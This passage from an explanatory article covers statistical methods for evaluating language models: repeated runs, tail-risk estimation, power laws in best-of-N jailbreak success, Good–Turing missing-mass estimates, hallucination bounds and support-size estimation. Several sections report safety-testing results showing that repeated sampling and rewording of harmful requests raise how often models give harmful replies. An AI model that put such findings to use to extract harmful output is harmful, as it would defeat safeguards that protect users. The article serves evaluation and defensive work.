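For the programming problems, w/σ² was about 0.28, so repeating runs is worthwhile once adding a problem uses more of the budget than about 3.5 runs. Five runs per problem are best when adding one uses as much of the budget as about 88 runs. For a failure with ρ = 0.1, w/σ² is 9, so if adding an input uses as much of the budget as 100 runs, the best K is 30.

Adding inputs is better when a new input takes no more work than a repeated run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a test where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly across questions from 0 to 1. Running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions cuts it by half and takes the same number of runs as repeating each question once.

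If the tester cares only about a fixed list of inputs and has run all of them, the first term disappears, because there are no other inputs to generalise to, and the variance is w/(MK). The tester can estimate w from two or three runs per input but not from one, because a single failure looks the same whether the input always fails or only sometimes does. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that uses disagreement between repeated runs to narrow the confidence interval. On a programming benchmark, with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, its intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, by a median of 31%.

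### What repeats can find

Repeats are most efficient on inputs that have already failed. Suppose the company runs 10,000 inputs once, sees ten failures, and reruns each of those ten inputs 100 times. All 1,000 reruns fail for the chatbot with a few bad inputs, compared with about one for the chatbot with evenly spread risk. An input's chance of failing in the first round is proportional to its p_i, so the expected share of failed reruns is the average of p_i², divided by p. When p is small, this is almost exactly ρ. With 1,000 extra runs, the company therefore learns whether it can block a handful of inputs or has to change the model.

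Repeats are also needed to work out the risk from a known list of inputs, such as the questions that a help desk gets every day. The chance of at least one failure across N inputs is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_N)

Jones and colleagues distinguish the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure across all queries, from the worst-query risk, which is the highest failure probability of any single query. Suppose that of 1,000 queries, 999 fail once in a million runs and one fails once in 100. The aggregate risk is 1.1% each time users go through the list, and about nine tenths of it comes from the one bad query. Running every query once would show no failures 98.9% of the time. Running each one 300 times would expose the bad query with 95% probability, but would take 300,000 runs.

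If every input is a fresh draw from what users send, the chance of at least one failure in N inputs depends only on the average failure rate p, and equals 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes this case from one where an attacker keeps trying the same harmful request. Over 1,000 fresh inputs, both of the chatbots above have a 63% chance of failing at least once. If a user picks one input at random and tries it 1,000 times, the chance is still 63% for the chatbot with evenly spread risk, but only 0.1% for the one with a few bad inputs.

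Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, report results on 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. For one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the rate of unsafe replies was almost the same with 5 runs per prompt (7.50%) as with 150 (7.54%), but the number of prompts that drew at least one unsafe reply rose from 771 to 1,554.

They then asked whether a tester could predict which prompts with no failures so far would fail later. A classifier trained only on the five-run results ranked these prompts, and the top tenth of the ranking contained 25% of those that failed in the longer test. Ranking them by similarity to prompts that had already failed put 24% in the top tenth. Either method helps a tester find more failures on a limited budget, though about three quarters of the prompts that failed later were outside the top tenth.

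Repeated runs can also expose faults in the test itself. Zhang and colleagues manually checked 18 grade-school maths problems on which a model gave consistent answers that rarely matched the expected one. They found that 8 had a wrong label or an ambiguous question.

### Why small probabilities read as zero

With K runs per input, the estimate of p_i can only be a multiple of 1/K. With 100 runs, an input that fails once in 1,000 runs on average will have an estimated failure rate of either zero or at least 1%. If p_i is well below 1/K, the estimate will usually be zero, and the rule of three can then only bound p_i below about 3/K.

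In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied outcomes too rare for an ordinary test to detect. They took 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without any of the tricks attackers use to get around refusals. Each of five open-weight models answered each request 10,000 times, giving 15.65 million replies in all. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. For comparison, each model also gave one "greedy" reply to each request, made by always taking the most probable next token.

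| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models also depends on K. With few runs, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 runs per request it had given them to more requests. A request is likely to show a failure within K runs only if its p_i is around 1/K or higher, so the curves can cross if Llama has more requests with very small probabilities. A count of "requests that ever fail" means little unless the tester states the number of runs per request. These are small models answering single questions without a reasoning step, so the percentages may not apply to larger systems.

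Counting requests with at least one harmful reply also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1 safe reply in 10,000, then 63% of requests that get only safe replies will appear to fail at least once in 10,000 runs. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge's false-alarm rate on its replies was no more than about 2 in 100,000, assuming the rate was the same for every request. The rate could be higher for other models, which phrase their refusals differently. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test in which a model answered 50 requests 100 times each. The share of requests with at least one "success" was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge. Some of the high-scoring replies were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

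A p_i also belongs to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. When the request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they put Llama-3.1-8B's chance of a harmful reply at about 1 in 8 million. When it was for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the chance was 28%. (They reached estimates as small as the first by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting the results.)

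Picking the worst of 25 noisy estimates would exaggerate the effect of wording, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the effect is large. In 100 runs per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of 100 original requests and to 61% of their worst rewordings. For Phi-4 the figures were 5% and 31%. Ten thousand runs on one wording therefore give a precise estimate for that wording only. Since a new wording takes almost no effort to produce, most of those runs would be better used on other wordings, although 25 versions of one request share a topic and don't count as 25 independent inputs.

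### How exponential curves add up to a power law

Testers often want to know what happens after far more attempts than they can afford to run. For a single input the answer is simple, because the chance that t attempts all go without the event is about e^(−t·p_i), which shrinks exponentially. But researchers who averaged over many maths problems, or over many jailbreak attempts, found that the share of inputs still without a success fell much more slowly, roughly as a power of t. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why. (Success here means a solved problem or a jailbreak that works, so an attacker's success is a failure for the safety tester.)

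The average depends on how many inputs have very small p_i. Suppose that near zero the density of p_i across inputs looks like C·p^(b−1), for some constants C and b. The share still without a success after t attempts is then about

∫ e^(−tp) · C·p^(b−1) dp = C · Γ(b) · t^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant once b is fixed. This is a power law with exponent b. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies a density of this kind near zero.

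For example, if the p_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the exact share is 1/(t + 1), so 10% of inputs have not yet succeeded after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. If every p_i were 0.5 instead, only 0.2% would remain after 9 attempts and practically none after 99. With an even spread, inputs with high p_i tend to succeed early, and those left after t attempts are mostly ones with p_i below about 1/t.

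Their data fit this account. The curve for each individual maths problem and jailbreak prompt was exponential. One model, Llama 3 8B, had not followed a power law in the earlier jailbreak experiments. They found that every prompt had eventually worked on it, so it had no group of prompts with very small p_i to slow the average down.

This makes estimation difficult, because the exponent depends on the inputs whose estimated p_i is zero. The usual method is to measure the success rate for every t up to K, fit a straight line on logarithmic axes, and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, identify three problems with this method. The points are not independent because they all come from the same runs, some points are much noisier than others, and the early part of the curve may have a different slope from the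 later part.

Schaeffer and colleagues instead choose a family of distributions for p_i and fit it to the counts. The exact p_i of an input with no successes is unknown, so they fit the distribution to put the observed share of such inputs between 0 and 1/K. On artificial data with a known exponent, the relative error was about ten times smaller than with the straight line. Kazdan and colleagues found that this method's grouping of inputs puts too much weight near zero, so they fit a Beta distribution directly to the counts. They also give more runs to the inputs with the fewest successes, since inputs that succeed easily provide almost no information about large t. With 10,000 runs in total, their forecasts were closer than those of the older methods to results from 10,000 runs per input.

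The form of the curve is disputed. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent for jailbreaks keeps changing as the number of attempts grows. Forecasts of the worst input at scale, like those of Jones and colleagues, depend instead on the largest p_i, which are the easiest to measure.

Any fit also requires an assumption about the requests that never worked in testing. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 harmful requests 100 times each, and 900 of them never produce a harmful reply. Those 900 may be unable to produce one, or each may produce one about once in 100,000 runs, in which case there would still be a 41% chance of seeing none in their 90,000 combined runs. If attackers then try every request 100,000 times, about 10% of the requests will have worked under the first explanation and about 67% under the second. A fitted Beta distribution rules out the first explanation because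 it assumes that every request works eventually.

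## Estimating the probability of outcomes never observed

A fitted distribution gives probabilities for inputs that never failed, but only by making assumptions about those inputs. The Good–Turing estimate makes no such assumptions and uses only the sample to estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of all unseen outcomes. It came from Alan Turing's codebreaking work with the statistician I. J. Good at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953.

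The estimate is the share of the sample made up of outcomes seen exactly once, known as singletons. Suppose the company sorts its 10,000 test conversations by what the user wanted and how the chatbot responded, and 12 kinds appear only once. The estimated missing mass is 12/10,000, or 0.0012. At a million conversations a day, about 1,200 would be of kinds that never appeared in the test.

### Why singletons measure what is missing

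If we remove one conversation from the sample, its kind is absent from the other 9,999 exactly when it is a singleton. Because the conversation is a random draw, the chance of this equals the expected missing mass of a sample of 9,999. Repeating the check for all 10,000 conversations finds 12 singletons, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 12/10,000.

The algebra is short. An outcome x with probability p(x) appears exactly once in n draws with probability n · p(x) · (1 − p(x))^(n−1). Adding these up over all outcomes and dividing by n gives

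E[singletons]/n = Σ p(x) · (1 − p(x))^(n−1) = E[missing mass after n − 1 draws]

The second equality holds because n − 1 draws all miss x with probability (1 − p(x))^(n−1), in which case x adds p(x) to the missing mass.

The estimate is slightly too high on average, because the missing mass after n draws is a little smaller than after n − 1. The difference is at most 1/n, and usually far less. If five of the company's kinds appear exactly twice, the difference is about 1 in 10 million.

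The argument fails if the draws are not independent. If the company wrote its conversations from 400 templates, a rare kind that only one template can produce may appear several times, so it does not count as a singleton and the estimate comes out too low. Leaving out a whole template at a time, and counting the conversations whose kind appears under no other template, corrects this.

### How large the error can be

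McAllester and Ortiz (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*, proved that for any distribution, the chance that the missing mass exceeds its average by more than ε is at most e^(−nε²). Changing one conversation changes the number of singletons by at most two, so the chance that the singleton share falls more than ε below its average is at most e^(−nε²/2). Setting each bound to 2.5% gives margins of 0.019 and 0.027, which add up to about 0.05. The company can claim with 95% confidence only that the missing mass is below about 0.05, which is forty times its estimate. Reducing the combined margin to 0.0012 would take about 15 million conversations.

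A tester can get a much tighter guarantee by splitting the sample. The first 5,000 conversations determine which kinds count as seen, and the other 5,000 are an ordinary test for the event "a kind not seen in the first half". If nine of the second 5,000 belong to new kinds, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the probability of that event is 15.7/5,000, or 0.0031. The missing mass can only shrink as the sample grows, so the same bound applies after all 10,000.

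The average squared error (the risk) gives a better idea of the typical error. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, showed that for large n the worst-case risk of Good–Turing is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, and that no estimator can have a worst-case risk below 0.25/n. Taking square roots at n = 10,000 gives a typical worst-case error of about 0.0079 for Good–Turing and at least 0.005 for any other method. By this measure, Good–Turing leaves little room for improvement.

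But the distributions that produce these figures have a large missing mass. The one that gives 0.608/n has about 1.17n equally likely outcomes, and a sample of size n misses about 43% of its probability, so an error of 0.0079 is less than 2% of the true value. The lower limit comes from a distribution with half its probability on one outcome and the rest spread so thinly that no other outcome repeats, which makes estimating the missing mass the same problem as estimating the bias of a coin.

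The company's missing mass is far smaller, so its error in absolute terms is smaller too. Rajaraman and colleagues' formula for the risk depends on the numbers of outcomes seen once and twice. When the missing mass is small, the typical error is about

√(singletons + 2 × outcomes seen twice)/n

With 12 singletons and five kinds seen twice, the standard error is √22/10,000, or about 0.0005. The relative error is 39%, which is probably good enough for planning. It is large because there are only 12 singletons, and a larger sample would reduce it only if the number of singletons grew.

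### When more data help

Whether singletons become more numerous as the sample grows depends on how quickly probabilities fall from the most common kind to the rarest. In a geometric distribution with ratio one half, probabilities halve at each rank. In a power law, they fall much more slowly, for example in proportion to 1/rank².

| Distribution of kinds | Sample size | Expected singletons | Typical error relative to the average missing mass |
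|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, ratio one half | 10,000 | 1.4 | 118% |
| Geometric, ratio one half | 1,000,000 | 1.4 | 118% |
| Power law, 1/rank² | 10,000 | 69 | 15% |
| Power law, 1/rank² | 1,000,000 | 691 | 4.7% |

Under the geometric distribution, only a few kinds have a probability near 1/n at any sample size n. The ones that appear vary by chance, and about 19% of samples contain no singletons, which gives an estimate of zero. Under the power law, the number of kinds with a probability near 1/n grows with n. Some appear once and many similar ones do not appear, so the kinds seen once are a reliable guide to the unseen ones.

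Good–Turing's relative error shrinks to zero whenever the expected number of singletons grows without limit, as Mossel and Ohannessian report from earlier work. For power laws, *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) showed that no estimator can converge at a faster rate than Good–Turing. When probabilities are proportional to 1/rank², the relative error shrinks as n^(−1/4), so a sample a hundred times larger reduces it by a factor of about three.

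A tester can count the outcomes seen exactly once after 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 conversations. The estimate is likely to be useful if that count keeps rising, and mostly noise if it stays at one or two.

### Why no estimator works for every distribution

Mossel and Ohannessian's impossibility theorem applies to every estimator, so Good–Turing's failure on the geometric distribution is not merely a result of choosing the wrong estimator.

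Their proof starts from the geometric distribution with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They split every outcome after the first into a pair, giving one member a quarter of its probability and the other three quarters. Which member gets the larger share can vary from pair to pair, so each pattern of choices defines a different distribution.

Take two patterns that agree on every pair before the k-th and disagree on the k-th. Let q be the total probability of the k-th pair, which is also the total probability of all later pairs together. Suppose a sample contains every outcome up to and including the first member of the k-th pair, and no others. The missing outcomes are then the second member of that pair and all later pairs. The missing mass is 3q/4 + q = 7q/4 under one distribution and q/4 + q = 5q/4 under the other, so the two differ by a factor of 7/5.

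Mossel and Ohannessian match the draws from the two distributions so that, whenever this event happens, both produce the same sample. They set n = 6.5 × 2^k, which keeps the expected number of draws from the k-th pair at 3.25. The event then has a probability of at least 2 in 10,000, however large k is.

An estimator must return the same number for the same sample, and one number cannot be close to both 7q/4 and 5q/4, so the estimate is inaccurate for at least one of the two choices for the k-th pair. Fixing such a choice for each pair in turn gives a single distribution on which the estimator fails at n = 13, 26, 52 and so on indefinitely.

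The estimator fails even if its designer knows that the true distribution belongs to this family. The free choice within each pair removes the link between common and rare outcomes that makes an exactly geometric distribution learnable.

Ayed and colleagues found a simpler proof, in which the distribution itself is random. In one version, the first outcome gets a random share of the total probability, uniform between 0 and 1, the second gets a random share of what remains, and so on. After n draws, the missing mass has a 95% chance of lying between 0.025/n and 3.7/n, whatever the sample contained. The upper limit is almost 150 times the lower one, and this ratio does not shrink as n grows, even for someone who knows the random process that generated the distribution.

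### The probability beyond the largest value

The missing outcomes in the first proof form an unbroken run at the end of the list, so their total probability is also a tail probability. Mossel and Ohannessian use this to extend the theorem to continuous quantities such as waiting times, where the goal is to estimate the chance that a new draw exceeds the largest so far. They divide an exponential distribution into blocks and shift probability between neighbouring blocks, as they did within pairs. Every estimator fails on some distribution in the same sense as before.

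For every continuous distribution, the probability beyond the largest value lies between 0.025/n and 3.7/n in 95% of samples of n draws, as in the random-distribution example. For 10,000 draws, that is between 2.5 and 370 in a million. The theorem means that nobody can narrow this range to a precise estimate without an assumption about the tail, so methods for extrapolating beyond the largest value start by making one.

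### Newer estimators

Good–Turing also gives a probability for each outcome that did appear. If r is the number of times an outcome appeared, the estimate is

(r + 1)/n × (number of outcomes seen r + 1 times)/(number of outcomes seen r times)

Each of the company's 12 singleton kinds gets 2/10,000 × 5/12, or about 0.8 in 10,000, a little less than its observed share of 1 in 10,000. The formula is unreliable for common outcomes. If no kind appears exactly eight times, every kind seen seven times gets an estimate of zero. Users therefore smooth the counts by hand, or switch to plain frequencies above a threshold they choose.

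*Besting Good–Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that removes most of this tuning. It finds the mix of underlying probabilities that makes the observed counts most likely, then uses that mix to adjust the estimate for every outcome. The gap between this estimator and an ideal one that knows the list of true probabilities, but not which outcome each one belongs to, shrinks roughly as n^(−2/3). For the standard modified Good–Turing estimator, the gap can shrink no faster than roughly n^(−1/2). The new estimator was also more accurate in experiments on English text and US census data.

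These gains are in accuracy over the whole distribution, and the method needs a list of all possible outcomes. Unseen outcomes are still a problem because their estimated probability can be exponentially small. Han and colleagues' guarantee therefore requires adding a small constant to the estimate for those outcomes.

Other work aims to reduce the small bias that remains when the sample size is fixed. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) describes an alternative estimator with minimal bias, and a procedure that searches for the estimator with the smallest mean squared error for a particular distribution. For the company, the bias is already about five thousand times smaller than the typical error, so only the search procedure could make a noticeable difference.

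### Deciding what counts as the same outcome

The company's count of 12 singletons depends on how it sorted the conversations. If it treated two conversations as the same only when every word matched, nearly all 10,000 would be singletons and the estimate would be close to 1. That would be correct, since the next conversation will almost certainly not match an earlier one word for word, but it wouldn't help the company judge safety. If the company used five broad categories, there would probably be no singletons and the estimate would be 0, even if a category such as "medical advice" included a type of dangerous reply that had not yet occurred.

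A useful definition puts two conversations in the same kind if the company would handle them in the same way. The company should settle the definition before looking at the singletons, because a reviewer who files every odd conversation under the nearest existing kind will push the estimate towards zero, and one who opens a new kind for each will push it up. Labelling errors can also inflate the estimate. If a classifier invents a new kind for 1 conversation in 1,000, it adds ten singletons to the sample of 10,000, almost as many as the company found in total.

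The leave-one-out argument also works when similarity is easier to define than a fixed list of kinds. The share of outputs with no close match among the others estimates the chance that the next output will have none. *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) analyses a related quantity, the chance that a new draw is similar to some value seen exactly k times, where k is at least 1. One draw may be close to several such values, which makes the analysis harder, but Yi proved that this overlap does not change the order of the worst-case risk. For k up to n/2, that order is √k/n, as it is when only identical values match. The result does not cover values with no match at all, which Yi leaves to earlier work by Maurer.

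The missing mass also includes every unseen kind, harmless or not. If most new kinds are ordinary requests on new topics, few of the 1,200 unfamiliar requests the company gets each day will be failures. *NOVA* (2026), which studies the use of AI to generate discoveries, similarly notes that because some candidates are invalid, the estimated chance of something new is only an upper bound on the chance of something new and valid.

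### Singletons and hallucination

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the Good–Turing argument to explain some of them in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Their main example is birthdays. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model can only guess if the date wasn't in its training data.

They define the singleton rate as the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well remember the facts it saw once, but the singleton rate estimates how often it will be asked about facts it never saw, and the errors come from those.

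Their theorem covers a model trained on N examples. With probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

W is the smallest number of wrong answers available to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures miscalibration (explained below). With a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the guaranteed error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. For 10,000 examples the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The paper also describes an algorithm that produces a calibrated model with an error rate at most slightly above the singleton rate, so a much stronger general bound is impossible.

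The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The facts are arbitrary, meaning that each correct answer is an independent random choice from the possible ones.
- There is only one way to write each fact.
- The training data contain no errors, and the questions put to the model come from the same distribution as those in training.
- The model is calibrated, in a limited sense. The total probability it gives to the answers it rates above a threshold (1/364 for birthdays) matches how often such answers occur in the training distribution. The gap between the two is δ.

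Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if the training data contain mistakes or state facts in several ways. Their result assumes calibration, which a developer can choose to give up. They argue that the first stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate text, naturally produces a small δ. Later training often changes this. A system that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated to ordinary text. They therefore describe hallucination as inevitable only for base models, which have gone through only the first stage.

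Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating just by being uncalibrated. They used an earlier version of the framework by Kalai and Vempala (2024), where a statement counts as true if the source of the training text could produce it. They assumed that true statements are rare among all possible statements and that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, any model that produces statements outside its training data will almost certainly hallucinate, calibrated or not. If at most one in a million unseen statements is true, then with 99% probability at least 99.99% of the model's new output is false.

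The conclusion depends heavily on the second assumption. A model that has learned addition can correctly add two numbers that never appeared together in its training data, so for that model some unseen statements are far more likely to be true than others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) distinguishes systematic facts, which follow from rules, from arbitrary ones, such as the year a novel came out. The argument applies only to arbitrary facts.

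So far, the experiments have used simple models. Miao and Kearns (2026) found in simulations that hallucination rises with the amount of novelty in the training set, as the theory predicts. Das and Srivastava used 2,350 customer reviews to train models that predict each word from the few before it. They counted an output as a hallucination if a judge decided it could not be a review. The share of outputs outside the training data closely tracked the share of hallucinations, whether the judge was a person or one of four language models. They say it is unclear whether the same holds for modern language models.

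### Has the right answer appeared yet?

The missing mass also helps decide how many times to ask a model the same question. Suppose a doctor asks a model a question ten times and gets one answer six times, another twice, and two others once each. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next answer will be new is 2/10.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) uses the estimated missing mass in conformal prediction. The method returns a set of answers that the model produced and adds a label, "Everything Else", when the correct answer may not be among them. A set with that label always counts as containing the correct answer but is of little use, so the aim is to use the label as rarely as possible. The estimate helps to decide when to include it.

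They also estimate how much the missing mass would fall with one more query, and stop when the expected fall becomes too small. The estimate uses the number of answers seen exactly twice. In the example, there is one such answer, so the expected fall is about 2/(10 × 9), or 0.02. They then spend a fixed query budget on the questions where another query is most likely to produce a new answer. On three open-ended tasks with two language models, the method returned "Everything Else" less often than earlier methods while keeping the required coverage.

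If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its estimated missing mass is zero, so Good–Turing alone cannot show that the correct answer is in the set. The guarantee comes from calibration on questions with known answers. If the user allows a 10% error rate, the set contains the correct answer or the "Everything Else" label at least 90% of the time, on average over questions. This holds even if the Good–Turing estimates are poor, but poor estimates make the sets less informative.

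## Estimating how many outcomes are possible and how many a model covers

The total probability of the unseen outcomes does not determine how many of them there are. Because of hidden mass, a sample alone cannot set an upper limit on the support size, the number of possible outcomes. If a billion kinds of conversation share one millionth of the total probability, the company's 10,000 test conversations contain none of them 99% of the time. A larger sample does not solve the problem, because the hidden kinds could share a billionth of the probability instead. I. J. Good thought it usually possible to find "only an approximate lower bound to that number" (quoted in Ferreira Pinto and Harms, 2026, *Testing Support Size More Efficiently Than Learning Histograms*).

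### Assuming a smallest probability

The problem can be solved if every possible outcome has a probability of at least 1/k for some known k. This condition always holds when the draws come from a finite list. If the company keeps a log of a million conversations and labels random ones, every kind in the log makes up at least a millionth of it. Next year's conversations have no such minimum, so any value of k is a guess.

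The simplest estimate is the number of distinct kinds in the sample. A kind at the floor probability of 1/k is absent from n draws with probability of about e^(−n/k), so coming within εk of the true number can take k · ln(1/ε) draws. For a log of a million entries (k = 1,000,000) and ε = 1%, that is 4.6 million draws, which is more work than labelling every entry in the log.

Valiant and Valiant (2010), in *Estimating the unseen*, showed that about k/log k draws are enough for any fixed ε, and proved in a companion paper that no method can do fundamentally better. Wu and Yang (2015), in *Chebyshev polynomials, moment matching, and optimal estimation of the unseen*, then worked out how the requirement depends on the error:

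n ≈ c · (k/ln k) · ln²(1/ε)

They showed that, for large k, the constant c lies between about 0.07 and 0.40. The company would therefore need between 100,000 and 620,000 labels, considerably fewer than if it labelled everything.

The error is a fraction of k, though, not of the true support size. Here the error is 10,000 kinds, which makes the estimate useless if the log contains only 200. The formula also describes the worst case. *Data Amplification* (2019) suggests that far fewer draws should suffice for some distributions, such as those concentrated on a few outcomes.

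### Why the limit exists

The proof constructs two distributions that have different numbers of possible outcomes but produce nearly identical samples. In a small version, one chatbot's conversations fall evenly into 200,000 kinds, while another's fall into 300,000 kinds, of which 200,000 each have a probability of 1 in 600,000 and 100,000 each have four times that probability.

For both chatbots, the chance that two random conversations are of the same kind is exactly 1 in 200,000, so a sample of 10,000 conversations contains about 250 matching pairs. The two differ only in matches of three or more. The first chatbot produces 4.2 matching triples on average and the second 5.1, but the count varies by about 2 by chance, so a tester has almost no way to tell 200,000 kinds from 300,000.

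This works because both lists of probabilities have the same sum and the same sum of squares (their first two moments). If the sums of cubes also matched, the difference would appear only in matches of four samples. Wu and Yang match about log k moments while keeping every probability at or above 1/k, and choose the pair of distributions with the largest gap in support size. No estimator can have an error much smaller than that gap.

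Their estimator uses the same mathematics. It gives each observed outcome a weight that depends on how many times the outcome appeared, and adds up the weights. Outcomes that appeared more than about log k times get a weight of 1. The weights for rarer ones alternate between high and low, to compensate for outcomes that did not appear at all. An outcome with probability p then adds an average error of

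e^(−np) · P(p)

where P is a polynomial determined by the weights. P must equal −1 at p = 0, because an outcome that never appears contributes nothing to the sum. It should be as close to zero as possible for every p from 1/k up to the point where outcomes reliably appear often. Chebyshev polynomials are the known solution to this problem. Without a floor, P would have to jump from −1 to 0 immediately, which no polynomial can do.

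Wu and Yang tested the method on twenty years of *New York Times* articles, which contain a billion words, about two million of them distinct. Their estimate of the number of distinct words from 20% of the text was off by about 10%. They attribute the error to sampling whole paragraphs, since words within a paragraph are not independent draws.

Outside information can further reduce the sample size needed. *Learning-Based Support Estimation in Sublinear Time* (Eden, Indyk and colleagues, 2021) used a neural network to estimate how common each sampled item was, grouped items of similar frequency, and applied a separate polynomial to each group. The method cut relative error by up to a factor of three on search queries and network traffic.

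### Predicting the new outcomes in a larger sample

The company could ask how many new kinds the next 10,000 conversations will contain, instead of how many kinds exist. Answering this requires no floor, because kinds too rare to have appeared so far will mostly not appear in those conversations either. Acharya, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *INSPECTRE*, call the expected number of distinct outcomes in m draws the support coverage.

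Good and the statistician G. H. Toulmin found a formula in 1956. Suppose the new sample is t times as large as the old one. An outcome that appears λ times on average in the old sample is absent from it with probability e^(−λ), and appears in the new one with probability 1 − e^(−tλ). Expanding the second expression as a series gives

e^(−λ) · (tλ − t²λ²/2! + t³λ³/3! − …)

Apart from the powers of t, each term is the probability that the outcome appears exactly once, exactly twice, and so on. Adding up over all outcomes gives an estimate that uses only the sample:

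new outcomes ≈ t · (number seen once) − t² · (number seen twice) + t³ · (number seen three times) − …

For a single extra draw, t is 1/n and the first term is the Good–Turing estimate. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) retells the classic example of the naturalist Steven Corbet, who trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years and caught 118 species once, 74 twice and 44 three times. The formula predicts that another two years would add 118 − 74 + 44 − … = 75 species.

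Efron and Thisted (1976), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, applied the formula to Shakespeare. His known works contain 884,647 words, of which 31,534 are distinct. Of these, 14,376 appear once, 4,343 twice and 2,292 three times. For an equally large body of newly discovered work, the formula predicts 11,430 distinct words that don't appear in the known works, with a standard error of 178. This assumes that the new work resembles the old, and they warn that the prediction would fail for a collection of business letters.

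### Past a doubling

When t is greater than 1, the powers of t grow without limit and the estimate becomes unstable. If ten tosses of a coin give five heads and five tails, the formula predicts 64 new faces in the next twenty tosses, but if they give six heads and four tails, it predicts −80.

For twice as much new Shakespeare (t = 2), stopping the sum after one, two, three and up to seven terms gives:

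28,752; 11,380; 29,716; 6,308; 39,684; −13,884; 67,780

Any fixed stopping point is therefore arbitrary. But the sums alternately overshoot and undershoot, so averaging over different stopping points cancels much of the error. Efron and Thisted weight the stopping points with a binomial distribution. With at most nine terms, the average for t = 2 is about 19,500. A separate model by the statistician R. A. Fisher, which assumes a particular shape for the distribution of word frequencies and fits Shakespeare's counts very well, gives 19,800.

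The maximum number of terms still matters. For t = 10, nine terms give 45,188 new words with a standard error of 3,994, while nineteen terms give 53,867 with a standard error of 702,566. Neither standard error includes the bias from cutting the series short. Efron and Thisted therefore also used linear programming to find the fewest and the most new words consistent with the counts, allowing about one standard deviation of sampling error in each count.

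| New text, as a multiple of the known works | Fewest new words | Most new words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,205 | 11,732 |
| 3 | 23,828 | 29,411 |
| 5 | 29,898 | 45,865 |
| 10 | 34,640 | 86,600 |
| 20 | 35,530 | 167,454 |
| Unlimited | 35,554 | No limit |

The lower bound barely rises after t = 10, but the upper bound keeps growing because Shakespeare may have known a million more words so rare that we would expect only one of them to appear in a body of work as large as the one that survives. Efron and Thisted conclude that he knew at least 35,000 words he never used, for a total of at least 66,534.

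Wu and Yang's method gives an estimate of 63,148 to 73,460 words for Shakespeare's total vocabulary, but it assumes that each word he knew had a probability of at least 1/k. They set k to the number of words in English, between 600,000 and a million. This implies that Shakespeare would use every word he knew at least once per million words or so on average, which seems doubtful for a writer's rarest words.

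Efron and Thisted had no guarantee for their averaged estimator when t is greater than 1. Orlitsky and colleagues supplied one and found slightly better weights. For every distribution, the typical error, as a share of n · t, the largest possible number of new outcomes, is at most n^(−1/(2t)) up to a constant factor. Ignoring that constant, the bound at n = 10,000 is about 10% for t = 2 and 40% for t = 5. Always guessing half of n · t is never off by more than 50%, so the guarantee is not useful beyond about t = 6.6. This limit on t grows only with the logarithm of n, so doubling it takes a sample of 100 million.

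No method can extrapolate much further, because one that did could also estimate the support size from fewer draws than Wu and Yang's limit allows. In practice the estimator often does better than its guarantee. For example, Orlitsky and colleagues accurately predicted the number of distinct words in *Hamlet* from a random 20% of the text.

### Effective support size

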